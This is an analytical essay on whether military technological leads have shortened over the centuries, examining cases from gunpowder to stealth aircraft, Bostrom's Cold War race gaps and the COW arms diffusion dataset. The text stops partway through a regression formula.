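# The long-run trend toward faster diffusion of military technology

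## The claim that military leads are getting shorter

Military technology seldom stays with the state that first uses it. Gunpowder weapons, steam warships, tanks and nuclear bombs each began with one or a few users and then spread as other states bought, copied or independently developed them. Scholars call this diffusion. Until a technology reaches a rival, the first user has a lead, a period in which it can do something the rival cannot. Governments spend heavily on leads. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defence secretary, began a "third offset strategy" to keep American forces ahead through robotics, big data and similar technologies. In the thesis *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017), a US Air Force intelligence officer, reported estimates that the strategy would cost at least $18 billion in its first five years, and asked how long the resulting advantage would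 last.

Many strategists think military leads keep getting shorter, so that a lead that might once have lasted generations now lasts years. If leads have been shrinking for centuries, that might also be a reason to expect a company that is ahead in artificial intelligence to stay ahead only briefly. Whether the history supports that inference depends first on what the claim is and how anyone could measure it.

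### The claim and the evidence for it

Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay for The National Interest, counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, from the English longbowmen of the Hundred Years' War to nuclear missiles. By a military revolution he meant a large jump in fighting power, often tenfold or more, that comes when armed forces combine new technology with new tactics and new organisation. The second of his seven lessons from these cases is that "the competitive advantages of a military revolution are increasingly short-lived". The military historian and columnist Max Boot (2006), in *The Race for Military Dominance*, wrote that few technologies, if any, "will remain the property of one country for long". In his examples, France matched the Prussian needle gun, an early breech-loading rifle, less than four years after the battle of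 Königgrätz in 1866, Germany matched the British battleship *Dreadnought* three years after its unveiling in 1906, and the Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. Boot had written in a newspaper column the day before, *Are we the Mongols of the Information Age?*, that "no military lead is ever safe".

Krepinevich found that a country with a military lead could stay dominant for a relatively long time before and during the Napoleonic wars. English archers helped destroy a French army at Crécy in 1346, but France did not exploit the new infantry methods until late in the fifteenth century. Napoleon's rivals needed at least a decade before they could compete with his army. After Napoleon, rivals responded faster. France launched a fast steam battleship in 1851 and began an ironclad fleet a few years later, and Britain matched and then exceeded the French effort.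 When Britain built the *Dreadnought*, Germany and the other major navies soon had similar ships. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States caught up with Germany's combination of tanks and aircraft within a few years. Krepinevich found no prolonged monopoly by a single competitor in the last two centuries of military revolutions. He thinks this is because military organisations know how much falling behind may harm them, so a state that gets a new technology first has to exploit it before its competitors "copy or offset the advantage".

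He added that a short lead can still decide a war, a caveat that people who repeat the claim tend to omit. Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval build-up, feared the years from 1906 to 1910, before German shipyards could partly cancel the British advantage. In 1940 the British and French had about as many tanks as Germany, of about the same quality, but Germany conquered France in six weeks because the French army could not change its methods in time. So even if leads have become shorter, they have not necessarily become less valuable.

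The evidence that leads are getting shorter is thin, since it consists of two slow responses and a handful of fast ones. The slow responses were to advantages that rivals could not simply buy. England had a pool of trained archers because it had spent decades fighting the Scots and Welsh, and Napoleon's advantage came largely from mass conscription, the self-sufficient division and a good staff system. A rich state with shipyards, by contrast, can order ironclads and dreadnoughts. Krepinevich's first lesson weakens the evidence further, because he says that in all his cases the major military organisations got access to the new technologies "fairly rapidly", and that those who fell behind had usually failed to build new concepts and organisations. If that was true in the fourteenth century as well as the twentieth, then armies have become faster at reorganising, but technology was never slow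 to spread. The German case fits this reading, since Germany's enemies already had tanks, aircraft and radios and had to learn a method for using them.

Boot's examples have a different weakness. The intervals, from cases spread across eight decades, are just under four years, three years and four years. They are good evidence that leads between industrial powers were short, but they show no decline. A decline appears only when they are compared with something much older, such as France's long failure to answer the longbow, and that again compares a rifle or a ship with a way of raising an army.

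The length of a lead is easy to confuse with two other quantities, the time a whole transition takes and the interval between revolutions. Krepinevich estimated that the change from wooden sailing ships to dreadnoughts took about half a century, and that the arrival of nuclear weapons with their missiles and doctrine took about fifteen years. In *The Military-Technical Revolution*, an assessment he wrote for the Pentagon in 1992, Krepinevich (2002) expected the interval between revolutions to shrink because technological change was accelerating. Both quantities could shrink while each leader kept its advantage until the next revolution.

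Those who believe in the trend usually give four causes for it:

- Trade, because states and firms sell weapons and components abroad. Boot's examples were computers, night-vision goggles and GPS trackers, which he saw passing to America's friends and enemies alike.
- Published science, which gives any state with trained researchers the principles behind a weapon, if not the weapon.
- Dual-use industry, meaning civilian industry whose products also have military uses. Krepinevich traced this back to the bell-founders whose casting method also served for cannon. In 1992 he expected commercial firms to develop more and more of the relevant technologies first, partly because commercial research was outgrowing defence research and partly because the end of the Cold War had weakened export controls.
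- Intelligence services, which steal designs. Brow credits Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, with considerably shortening the time the Soviet Union needed.

All four are proposed causes of a trend that still needs establishing, and that requires an agreed way to measure a lead.

### When a lead ends

One way to measure a lead is by catch-up time, the time until the first peer rival, a competitor with roughly comparable industry, science and money, fields an equivalent. Boot used this measure. It comes closest to telling a government how long it will be able to act freely, but it requires some judgement about what counts as an equivalent. Boot says Germany matched the *Dreadnought* after three years, while Krepinevich says Germany had only partly offset the British advantage after four.

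Measuring the time until most states have a technology, rather than the time until a rival catches up, gives very different results. Correlates of War's *Data Sets* include one built for this purpose, which records when states acquired each of 31 arms technologies, from the percussion-lock musket to the armed drone, between 1816 and 2023. A country's adoption lag is the time between a technology's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by that country. A rival caught up on the atomic bomb in 1949, but most states still don't have it, since only about nine have nuclear weapons today.

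A rival can also end a lead without having the weapon, by offsetting it with a countermeasure or a different weapon. Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, lists countering alongside adoption, alliance and neutrality as choices open to a state that faces a new weapon. For example, siege cannon began to batter towns into surrender in the 1420s, and in the sixteenth century engineers responded with low, thick-walled fortresses that could hold out for months or years without the defenders needing better cannon.

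Stealth aircraft show how much the catch-up and offset clocks can differ. *The Paradox of Military Technology*, published in The New Atlantis in 2006, reported that no other nation had deployed one, so the catch-up clock was still running. But Brow dates the end of America's "universal advantage" in stealth to 2002, because by about then China and Russia had begun to build layered defences meant to keep American forces at a distance. He concedes that the date is hard to fix. One could argue for 1999, when Serbia shot down an F-117, and 2002 is really the year an American think tank published its first papers on such defences. Offsets seldom have a clear start date, and in peacetime nobody can be certain whether they work.

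Measures of diffusion need not move together, and for civilian technology two of them have moved apart. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied two centuries of technology diffusion and found that poor countries' adoption lags had converged with those of rich countries, but that poor countries had fallen further behind in how intensively they used the technologies they adopted. Someone who looked only at arrival dates would therefore miss the widening gap in use.

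### Buying a weapon and being able to make it

In a dataset of acquisitions, a state that imports missiles counts the same as one that builds them. That is right for some purposes, since imported missiles can be as dangerous as domestic ones. Argentina sank two British ships in 1982 with French-made Exocet missiles. By 2006, according to The New Atlantis, about 70 countries owned a total of more than 75,000 anti-ship missiles. In *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, Watts (2013) expected short-range guided rockets, shells and missiles to spread quickly even to countries that could not produce them, since about ten countries made them and many of those would sell to anyone able to pay.

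A buyer has a weapon only as long as the seller cooperates, because it depends on the seller for spares, replacements and improvements and cannot build the next model. Krepinevich worried in 1992 that even the United States might become exposed to a "technological veto" by a foreign supplier. He also noted that the advanced technologies of the time might be fairly easy to buy yet very expensive to integrate into a working force. A rise in arms exports could therefore shorten adoption times considerably without changing how long a peer rival needs to make the weapon itself. Possession is enough when the claim is about how many enemies might have a weapon, but leads between great powers depend mostly on the ability to make and use it.

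### When a lead begins

The starting point is as open to choice as the end. A lead can be counted from the invention, from the first fielding, when a military has the weapon in service, or from the first battlefield proof. For cannon, these dates are far apart. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267, cannon appeared in significant numbers on European battlefields about sixty years later, and they began to transform sieges only in the 1420s. A count from the recipe is about a century and a half longer than a count from the sieges. Both counts also start in Europe. The New York Review of Books pointed out, in its review of the book behind Boot's articles, that the gunpowder revolution started in China and that Boot left this out. If the count starts there, the Europeans were the ones catching up.

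Boot measures the three leads from different kinds of event. He dates the needle gun's lead from Königgrätz, where the rifle was proven in battle, although the Prussian army had adopted it in the 1840s. He dates the *Dreadnought*'s from its unveiling, which is closer to first fielding, and the atomic bomb's from Hiroshima, when the bomb was fielded and proven at once. If he had dated the needle gun's lead from its adoption, that lead would have lasted more than twenty years, and his flat series would have become a steep fall, which would support the trend toward shorter leads.

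Michael Horowitz's theory of military diffusion, which Brow adopts, starts from a "demonstration point", when other states see what an innovation can do. This suits the question of how fast rivals react, because they can hardly copy something they don't know is possible. It works less well as a measure of the leader's advantage, since a state with a secret weapon is ahead before anyone else knows it, and spies may tell a rival long before any demonstration. First fielding avoids some of these problems and is usually easier to date, but a weapon that went unnoticed for decades would then appear to have given its owner a long lead. Any of these starting points would work for testing a trend, as long as the same one is used for every case.

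### Leads that have not ended

Some leads in recent technologies have not ended yet, which would make leads appear to be getting shorter even if nothing had changed. Suppose that in every period half of all leads last 5 years and the other half last 40, so that the true average is always 22.5 years. Someone calculating the averages in 2013 would correctly get 22.5 years for leads that began around 1900, because all of them have ended. Of the leads that began in 1991, only the short ones have ended, and their average is 5 years. Including the unfinished leads at their length so far, 22 years, raises the average to 13.5, which is still much too low. The closer a period is to the present, the more of its long leads are left out or counted at only part of their eventual length.

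A table of finished leads drawn up in 2013 would have left out the most important lead of recent decades, the American lead in long-range precision strike, because it had not ended. Long-range precision strike is the ability to find distant targets, including moving ones, and hit them almost at once, using a network of sensors, communications and guided weapons. The United States first demonstrated it in the Gulf War of 1991. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that a long-term American monopoly "would seem impractical", and Watts recalls that many American observers in the 1990s expected the new capability to spread rather quickly. In 2013 it was still, in Watts's words, a "virtual monopoly" of the US military.

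Since then the gap has narrowed. In *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, a review of Krepinevich's latest book, *The Origins of Victory*, Overy (2024) judges the American lead "slender at best" and says that China and Russia caught up rapidly. The book's publisher describes the same lead as a near monopoly that lasted several decades. On either description, it ran far longer than any of Boot's three. One long lead does not refute the trend, and rivals may have been slow partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed and no peer was racing to catch up. But this was the lead Krepinevich warned his readers about in 1994.

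The remedy is to record an unfinished lead of 22 years as "at least 22 years" and to use survival analysis, which medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends. This method uses the years observed without assuming how much longer the lead will last. A cruder method is to calculate the share of leads that ended within ten years, including only those that began at least ten years before the count.

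### What a real trend would look like

If military leads are getting shorter, as measured by catch-up time, peer rivals should be taking less time to field their own equivalents of new weapons. The comparison should count from the same kind of starting event, cover weapons of similar complexity, and include leads that rivals have not yet closed. The decline should appear within the industrial age as well as between the longbow and the battleship. If leads that began after 1950 are as long as those from 1850 to 1950, the claim fails for the period that matters most to present policy, even if diffusion was much slower in the fourteenth century.

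If military leads are getting shorter as measured by adoption, the typical country's lag should fall from one technology to the next. The number of states has grown greatly since 1816, and a country that did not exist in 1880 could not have adopted the machine gun then, so the comparison needs a fixed group of countries or a correction for each country's age. It should also separate importers from producers, because a lag that falls only for importers is evidence of a busier arms market but little evidence that technical knowledge spreads faster.

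The time it takes rivals to offset a new weapon is the hardest to measure. If it were getting shorter, leaders would lose the weapon's practical benefit sooner, whether or not anyone copied it. The best sign would be a change in the leader's own behaviour, such as commanders no longer flying a route or planners no longer assuming access to a coast. Krepinevich's phrase "copy or offset" means that a lead ends when rivals do either. His claim that leads are getting shorter could therefore be true because countermeasures arrive faster, even if the technology itself spreads no faster than it did in Tirpitz's day.

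## How long famous military leads lasted

In the table below, each lead is the time between the first state reaching a milestone and the next serious competitor reaching the same one. The milestone is the first launch or test for ships, bombs and satellites, and entry into service for rifles, missiles and types of army. The last column gives the result of counting another way.

Most of the Cold War dates come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which tabulates six technology races between the superpowers. Bostrom used the typical gaps in these races as a guide to how far ahead the first project to build a superhuman AI might be.

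| Capability | First to have it | Next to have it | Lead | Counted another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder formula | China, 1044 | Europe, 1267 | 223 years | More than 350 years from the first Chinese gunpowder weapons |
| Gun | China, about 1288 | Europe, 1326 | About 40 years | 28 years from the oldest gun with a date on it |
| Napoleonic army | France, 1805 | Prussia, 1813 | 8 years | 20 years from French mass conscription in 1793 |
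| Needle gun | Prussia, 1841 | France, 1866 | 25 years | Under 4 years from the battle of Königgrätz |
| Seagoing ironclad | France, November 1859 | Britain, December 1860 | 13 months | 12 months between entries into service |
| Dreadnought | Britain, February 1906 | Germany, March 1908 | 25 months | 34 months between entries into service |
| Early-warning radar | Britain and Germany, both by 1938 | | None | 9 months in 1940 for Britain's air defence system, according to Brow |
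| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Decades, if the lead lasts until equal numbers |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months | 9 months to a partial equivalent in August 1953 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Soviet lead of 15 months between first long-range flights |
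| Multiple warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | |

The Napoleonic row is the least certain. Krepinevich's essay in The National Interest gives "at least a decade" for the other armies to become competitive, without a start or end date. France decreed mass conscription in 1793, but Napoleon first took the Grande Armée to war in 1805. Austria copied the French army corps and beat him at Aspern-Essling in 1809, then lost the war a few weeks later at Wagram. Prussia rebuilt its army after its defeat in 1806 and fought him with a conscript force in 1813. The lead would be four years if counted from 1805 to 1809, and twenty if counted from 1793 to 1813.

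### Gunpowder

The oldest surviving written formulas for gunpowder are in the *Wujing Zongyao*, a military manual that officials of China's Song dynasty compiled between about 1040 and 1044. The oldest in Europe is Roger Bacon's, from 1267, a little over two centuries later. But the Chinese were fighting with gunpowder well before the manual was written. According to Archaeology's *Fire Lances and Cannons* (2020), Chinese gunpowder weaponry was at least 400 years old by 1298, which would mean that it began by about 900 and that the lead lasted more than three and a half centuries.

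Guns spread much faster. Chinese archaeologists working at Xanadu, Kublai Khan's summer capital, found a bronze hand cannon stamped with a serial number and a date equivalent to 1298. Workshops do not usually number their first product, so the Chinese had probably been making guns for some time. Another gun, from Heilongjiang in the north-east, has no date on it, but archaeologists place it at about 1288 because battles were fought in the area then. In Europe, Florence recorded the manufacture of a cannon in 1326. The earliest European picture of a firearm, according to the University of Oxford's *Firearms*, is in a manuscript by Walter de Milemete from 1326–27. The gap between the Chinese and European evidence is about forty years, or about a century if a bronze cannon from Wuwei, in north-western China, is as old as some scholars think.

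Differences in contact probably explain why gunpowder took two centuries to reach Europe and the gun only four decades. For most of the period between the manual and Bacon, few people or goods passed directly between China and western Europe. In the thirteenth century the Mongols conquered much of Eurasia, and written formulas for gunpowder appeared in the Middle East and in Europe within about a generation of each other. If the Mongol conquests carried the knowledge west, then the long lead in gunpowder was due mostly to the lack of contact, and Europeans needed little time to copy it once contact was made. By the time the gun existed, Europe already had the powder, the contacts and founders who could cast bronze.

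Historians still disagree about whether Europeans copied the gun from China. Firearms are scarce in Middle Eastern records before the mid-fourteenth century and in Russian records before the end of that century, although both regions lie between China and the places where European guns first appear. Some scholars have therefore proposed that Europeans invented the gun independently. If they did, the forty-year gap between Chinese and European guns is very little evidence of how fast a design could travel.

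China's nearer enemies acquired gunpowder weapons in less than two centuries. The Jin dynasty, which took northern China from the Song in the 1120s, bombarded the Song city of Qizhou with iron-cased gunpowder bombs in 1221, and used bombs and fire lances (tubes on spears that spouted flame) against the Mongols in 1232. The Mongols were throwing explosive bombs at the Japanese by 1274. In Europe, the earliest evidence of guns comes from Italy and England, within about a year of each other. Too few documents survive to establish who was first, but nothing suggests that one European kingdom had guns for generations before its neighbours did.

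European guns remained unreliable long after they first appeared. Founders struggled with cast iron, and according to the University of Oxford account, early cannon burst because of air pockets, bad welds, uneven powder and stone balls of varying size. A bursting cannon killed King James II of Scotland at the siege of Roxburgh Castle in 1460, more than 130 years after Milemete's picture.

### The needle gun

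Prussia adopted Johann Nikolaus von Dreyse's needle gun in 1841. A soldier loaded it from the rear of the barrel, so he could reload lying down and fire several shots in the time a muzzle-loader took to fire one. France adopted its own breech-loader, the Chassepot, on 30 August 1866. Prussia's 25-year lead looks long, given that France was a neighbour with an excellent arms industry.

Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866, eight weeks before France decided to adopt the Chassepot rifle. Boot puts the French response at under four years from the battle, which roughly fits the time France needed to make the new rifles in quantity. It had about a million of them when the Franco-Prussian War began in July 1870. The time France took to match the needle gun can therefore reasonably be given as 25 years from Prussia's adoption of the gun to the French decision, eight weeks from the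 battle to that decision, or about four years from the battle to having the new rifles in quantity.

During the 25 years, France first chose not to copy the needle gun, though it could have, and then worked on making its own rifle. Prussia's rivals knew about the needle gun. Austrian troops fought beside Prussians who carried it against Denmark in 1864, yet Austria went to war with muzzle-loaders two years later. Foreign officers had real objections to the gun. Gas leaked from the breech, the needle broke, the range was shorter than that of the best muzzle-loading rifles, and many officers expected men who could fire quickly to waste their ammunition. Prussia itself issued the rifle only gradually, from 1848.

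Königgrätz removed most of those doubts. Britain also adopted a breech-loading conversion of its standard rifle in 1866, and Austria did so in 1867. The French could move quickly because Antoine Chassepot had been working on breech-loaders for years. His rifle had a better seal and about twice the range of the Prussian one, so France took the lead in rifles, but it still lost the war of 1870. This fits Boot's conclusion from his cases that the advantage goes to the state that best works out how to use a widely available weapon.

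Any shortening of leads since 1841 might therefore come from faster recognition, faster production, or both. Recognition probably did improve over the century, as armies built up general staffs, sent attachés abroad and ran their own trials. The *Dreadnought*'s importance was clear without a sea battle. But recognition can still fail, and Krepinevich points out that the French army kept resisting change even after the German campaign in Poland in 1939 alerted the world to the new methods. If recognition is the main delay, leads should be short in any period for spectacular innovations but may last decades for those that look dubious.

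### The superpower races

Bostrom estimates that the nearest follower trailed the leader by roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for the satellite, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for multiple independently targetable warheads, which let one missile strike several targets. These six gaps average about 26 months. They fell from four years in the 1940s to one month in 1961, then rose to five years in the 1970s. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects.

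He warns in a note that the gaps are often "somewhat arbitrary" because they depend on what counts as equivalent. The dates for the hydrogen bomb support this. He measures three years from the American test of November 1952 to the Soviet test of November 1955, the first in which most of the energy came from fusion. Brow ends with the Soviet test of August 1953, a bomb that used some fusion, and gets nine months.

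Which country led in intercontinental missiles depends on the measure. Bostrom counts deployed missiles, which puts the United States about four months ahead. But the Soviet R-7 made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957, and the American Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958. The length of the Soviet lead in human spaceflight also depends on the measure. The one-month gap is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in April 1961 and Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute suborbital flight in May. The United States put John Glenn into orbit in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

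The first American and Soviet atomic tests are well documented, but their dates reveal little about the size of the arsenals. Brow ends the American lead in 1949, although he cites figures of 3,127 American strategic warheads against 354 Soviet ones in 1960. He argues that once the other side could reply in kind, superior numbers gave nobody a usable edge. That is a reasonable view of nuclear weapons, but the same rule would work poorly for battleships.

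Informed people disagreed about how long the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to last at least twenty years, and was still dismissing Soviet industry in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, said in September 1945 that other countries could probably build a bomb within a few years because the basic principles were already known worldwide. The scientists were right, though spies also helped the Soviet Union.

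### Brow's comparison of radar, the bomb and stealth

Brow's thesis is a rare attempt to explain why some leads last longer than others. He compares three cases on four variables:

- Political context, meaning who the rivals were and how the great powers stood towards one another.
- Scientific capacity, industry and resources, which he measures with the Correlates of War project's index of national capability, a country's average share of the world total in six things (soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, population and urban population).
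- Security, meaning how well a state hid its own work and discovered its rival's.
- Systemic integration, meaning how well a state fitted the technology into a strategy and a working organisation.

He credits Britain with a lead of about nine months in radar in 1940, and the United States with leads of four years in the atomic bomb and almost twenty years in stealth aircraft, from the mid-1980s to 2002. Taken at face value, these leads get longer with time.

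Radar is the most instructive of the three cases because Britain gained more from it than Germany did, with worse equipment. German sets were more accurate and more mobile than the British Chain Home stations, and Germany had almost twice Britain's share of world capability in 1940 (0.171 against 0.094). But Britain had a definite use for radar, defence against bombers, because Germany had bombed London in the First World War. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding's Fighter Command connected the crude stations to command rooms that sent fighters up only when a raid was on its way. By the end of 1940, all this radar equipment had cost about as much as one battleship. Germany had no comparable aim and spread its effort over navigation, early warning and other uses.

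Secrecy and German preconceptions about radar helped Britain keep its lead. In the summer of 1939, a German airship searched for British radar signals with receivers set to the short wavelengths that German engineers used. General Wolfgang Martini of the Luftwaffe learned of transmissions at twelve metres but could not believe that anyone would use them for radar. In July 1940, the Luftwaffe's intelligence chief surveyed British air power without mentioning the radar network.

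Brow concludes from the three cases that systemic integration mattered most, followed by an unsettled political context. He ranks industry lower because any state that gets a lead must already have it, and security lower because secrecy lengthens a lead only slightly. He argues that political context matters because two evenly matched superpowers watch each other too closely for either to stay ahead. Among several powers, a rival may be looking elsewhere, and with only one superpower, there may be no capable rival.

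This is a persuasive account of how states gain an advantage, but a less persuasive one of how long they keep it. Brow writes that the length of a lead depends primarily on whether an adversary can match the leader's technical skill, which is closer to the variable he ranked third. Integration also mattered in only two of his three cases. He concedes it counted for less with the atomic bomb, which threatened a rival whether or not an army had reorganised around it.

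The three durations also measure different things. The radar lead is the period in which Britain used its system better, the atomic lead ends with a Soviet copy, and the stealth lead ends with countermeasures. By the test in the table, radar would score zero. The nine months given for radar are puzzling even on Brow's terms, because the Battle of Britain lasted less than four. With three cases and four variables, many other rankings would fit the evidence equally well. The American lead in stealth, for instance, lasted through the collapse of the Soviet Union, the only rival it was designed to counter, and good integration could not have caused that collapse.

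His index is less reliable for recent technology because it counts soldiers, steel and energy but leaves out electronics. As a result, it scores the Soviet Union above the United States throughout the 1980s. Brow reads the scores as near parity and infers that the Soviet Union could have built stealth aircraft but chose air defence. That may be true, but the index cannot establish it.

### Whether leads have shortened since 1860

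By 1860 peer rivals were already catching up within a few years. Britain launched the *Warrior* thirteen months after France launched the *Gloire*, and the *Warrior* was larger and had an iron hull, while the *Gloire* had iron plates over wood. If the needle gun's lead is measured from Königgrätz, the three industrial weapons from before 1914 (rifle, ironclad and dreadnought) had an average lead of about 29 months. Bostrom's Cold War races, excluding human spaceflight, average about 31 months. The leads are about the same length, even though a century of trade, published science and espionage separates the two groups.

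This result depends on the needle gun. If its lead starts in 1841, the earlier average rises to more than nine years and Cold War diffusion looks much faster. The table's rule counts from entry into service, so it is fair to give the needle gun a lead of 25 years. But the whole decline then comes from one rifle that rivals could have copied at any time but did not want.

A better argument for the trend is that weapons have become harder to make. France copied a rifle with the help of a gunsmith who had already done most of the work. The Soviet Union took about as long to copy the atomic bomb, which required reactors, a uranium industry and a nationwide effort. If leads last as long in harder technologies, that would mean rivals have become better at catching up. This is plausible, but it gives a government no reason to expect its next lead to be shorter than its last.

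The length of a lead also depends on the number of competitors. Bostrom notes that if finishing times vary at random, the gap between first and second shrinks as more projects take part. For equally able competitors with normally distributed finishing times, the expected gap is 1.13 standard deviations with two competitors and 0.67 with five. Europe before 1914 had five or six great powers and the Cold War had two, so the later leads should have been much longer if nothing else had changed. On this model, the average leads imply that the standard deviation of finishing times fell from about 43 months to about 27. This is the best evidence for a real speed-up in these cases, but it assumes that five powers were competing in each pre-1914 race, and in 1859 probably only Britain and France were.

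Bostrom, who accepts the trend, supports it with long leads in technologies that are not weapons. China kept its hold on silk for more than two thousand years, and it was making porcelain by about 600, which Europeans mastered only in the eighteenth century. Wheeled vehicles reached the Americas only after Columbus. These gaps were between societies that had little or no contact, but he compares them with the gap between two superpowers that watched each other constantly. His account of wheeled vehicles includes a fairer comparison, since they appeared at several sites across Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC. Those appearances may have been centuries apart, but that is a far smaller gap than the one with the Americas.

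Large gaps between unequal states have not disappeared. By Bostrom's dates, France had missiles with multiple warheads fifteen years after the United States, and China launched its first astronaut 42 years after Gagarin. Boot lists the Chinese, the Ottoman Turks and the Indians among the empires that missed whole revolutions, in their case the Industrial Revolution. European armies kept their lead over these empires for generations, while losing their leads over one another within a few years.

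The longbow fits this explanation poorly, because France was England's neighbour and still took more than a century to respond. The speed-up may be real for ways of raising and organising men, such as the English archers and Napoleon's army, but two old cases and the French failure in 1940 are limited evidence. For devices, the change the cases support is the near disappearance of isolated societies. A state can no longer keep a device to itself for centuries merely because nobody else has heard of it. This matters for the world as a whole but does not shorten a state's lead over a peer.

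### Why the cases can settle so little

Twelve rows is a small sample, and several of them depend on one another. The same Soviet rocket family included the first intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite and Gagarin, so three of Bostrom's six races are nearly one race. The gaps in the six races have a standard deviation of about 26 months, as large as their average. A conventional 95 percent confidence interval for that average runs from roughly zero to about four and a half years, so typical leads could have halved or doubled since 1860 without the change being detectable in these cases.

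Writers also choose cases because they are famous, and a case usually becomes famous because a rival responded. Bostrom, for example, picked technologies that both superpowers thought important enough to pursue, which excludes anything that one of them ignored for thirty years. A sample chosen this way will contain mostly short leads, even if long leads are common among military technologies overall.

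Some leads stay secret while they last. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the essentials of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academic researchers independently published equivalent ideas in 1976 and 1978, ending the British lead after several years without any demonstration to copy. Outsiders learned of the British work only decades later. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions of this kind, which need no new physical infrastructure, may be a closer guide to AI than bombs and rockets are. Nobody knows how many similar leads are still secret or how long they have lasted.

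## How fast arms and civilian technologies spread between countries since 1800

Twelve famous cases are too few to show whether leads have shortened, so it helps to look at many weapons in many countries. Jacob Gerner Hariri, a political scientist, and Asger Mose Wingender, an economist, built the Correlates of War dataset on arms, originally to study how governments repress their own people. Their paper *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (2025) describes the first version, which covers 29 weapons and goes back a century and a half further than the usual databases of arms transfers. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) presents a later version with 31 weapons, including ballistic missiles.

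Economists have collected similar records for civilian technologies such as the telegraph and the mobile phone, and adoption lags for these technologies have become much shorter. If arms followed the same course, the civilian record would be good evidence that military leads have also become shorter.

### How the arms dataset works

Hariri and Wingender included only equipment designed to kill, which leaves out radar, armoured personnel carriers, tactics and organisation. They also left out nuclear weapons, missile defences, warships (because landlocked countries have no use for them) and anything that governments rarely use at home. Seven categories remained: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. Danish military historians and officers helped them pick the major steps within each category, such as the breech-loading rifle or the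 second generation of jet fighters. An improvement to an existing type of weapon qualified only if it raised something measurable, such as range or rate of fire, and came into widespread use. Improvements that stayed with one or two states could not qualify, so the dataset has a milder form of the bias that affects famous cases.

A weapon counts as in use once it belongs to the armament of a state's armed forces or police. Prototypes and manufacturers' samples do not count. The year of adoption is the first year of use. When a state adopts a better weapon in the same category, the old one counts as superseded. For example, France got its first effective breech-loading artillery in 1877 and a better kind of gun in 1898, so breech-loading artillery counts as in use there from 1877 to 1897 and as superseded from 1898.

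The adoption dates come from about 500 sources, including declassified intelligence reports, the trade registers of Colt and Krupp, and newspaper articles on arms deals. For 95.5 percent of the 5,320 pairs of a state and a weapon, Hariri and Wingender know the year of adoption, or know that the state already had the weapon when the record began or still lacked it in 2023. For the rest they know only a range of years, and more than half of those ranges are shorter than five years.

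The gun that France adopted in 1898 was the 75-millimetre field gun, model 1897, the first practical gun with a hydraulic mechanism that absorbed the recoil, so its crew could fire again without re-aiming. (Hariri and Wingender call such guns recoilless.) Germany adopted an equivalent made by Krupp in 1904, so its adoption lag was six years. Because Germany was France's main rival, those six years are also a catch-up time, about twice the 34 months that Germany needed to put its answer to the *Dreadnought* into service a few years later.

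An adoption lag does not include the time between invention and first adoption, which can be long. Alexander Forsyth patented the percussion lock in 1807. It made muskets misfire much less, but European armies did not adopt it until the 1830s.

The data record whether a state had a weapon, but not how many it had. Hariri and Wingender argue that this omission matters little, because an army is a single buyer that wants standard equipment and replaces old weapons quickly. Russia adopted the Mosin-Nagant rifle in 1891 and within five years had two million, enough for all its soldiers. The argument is convincing for rifles but less so for jet fighters, because a state that flies a dozen for show would count the same as one that flies a thousand.

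### Rifles spread to almost everyone and jets did not

Hariri and Wingender plotted, for five weapons, the share of states that had adopted each one by each year after its first adoption. All five curves were S-shaped, with a few states adopting early, most following quickly once the weapon had proved effective, and a few holding out.

Breech-loading rifles spread quickly. Only a few of Prussia's allies had copied the needle gun before the wars of 1864 and 1866, but by 1870 nearly every state had a breech-loader. None of the other four technologies (recoil-absorbing artillery, the early tank, the first generation of jet fighters and the armed drone) has reached every state within fifty years of its first adoption, though fifty years have not yet passed for the drone.

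The oldest of the five weapons spread the most completely, which at face value is the opposite of the trend that strategists describe. Hariri and Wingender think the reason is probably price. A rifle costs far less than a tank or an aircraft, and some small countries chose to do without the expensive weapons and rely on allies or their remoteness. The group of states also differs between weapons, because Hariri and Wingender counted only states that existed throughout the fifty years, to keep new countries from distorting a curve. For a weapon first adopted in 1841, these are mostly European and Latin American states, while for the jet fighter they include many more countries in Asia and the Middle East.

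They then averaged each country's lags over two centuries, setting the lag at fifty years wherever a state had still not adopted a weapon. Western Europe, Russia and the United States have the shortest averages, between five and ten years. These averages are well above zero because the leader kept changing. Prussia and then Germany led for much of the nineteenth century and the United States for most of the twentieth, so each spent a long time as a follower.

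Average lags of five to ten years are much longer than the two or three years typical of famous cases such as the ironclad and the hydrogen bomb. This is partly because the averages cover every advanced state, not just the first to catch up. The rest of the gap is probably because famous cases tend to be those with short leads.

### War and neighbours speed adoption

To find out what makes a state adopt sooner, Hariri and Wingender ran a regression on 1,064 adoptions. In simplified form it is

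lag(i, j) = a(i) + b(j) − β · X(i, j) + error

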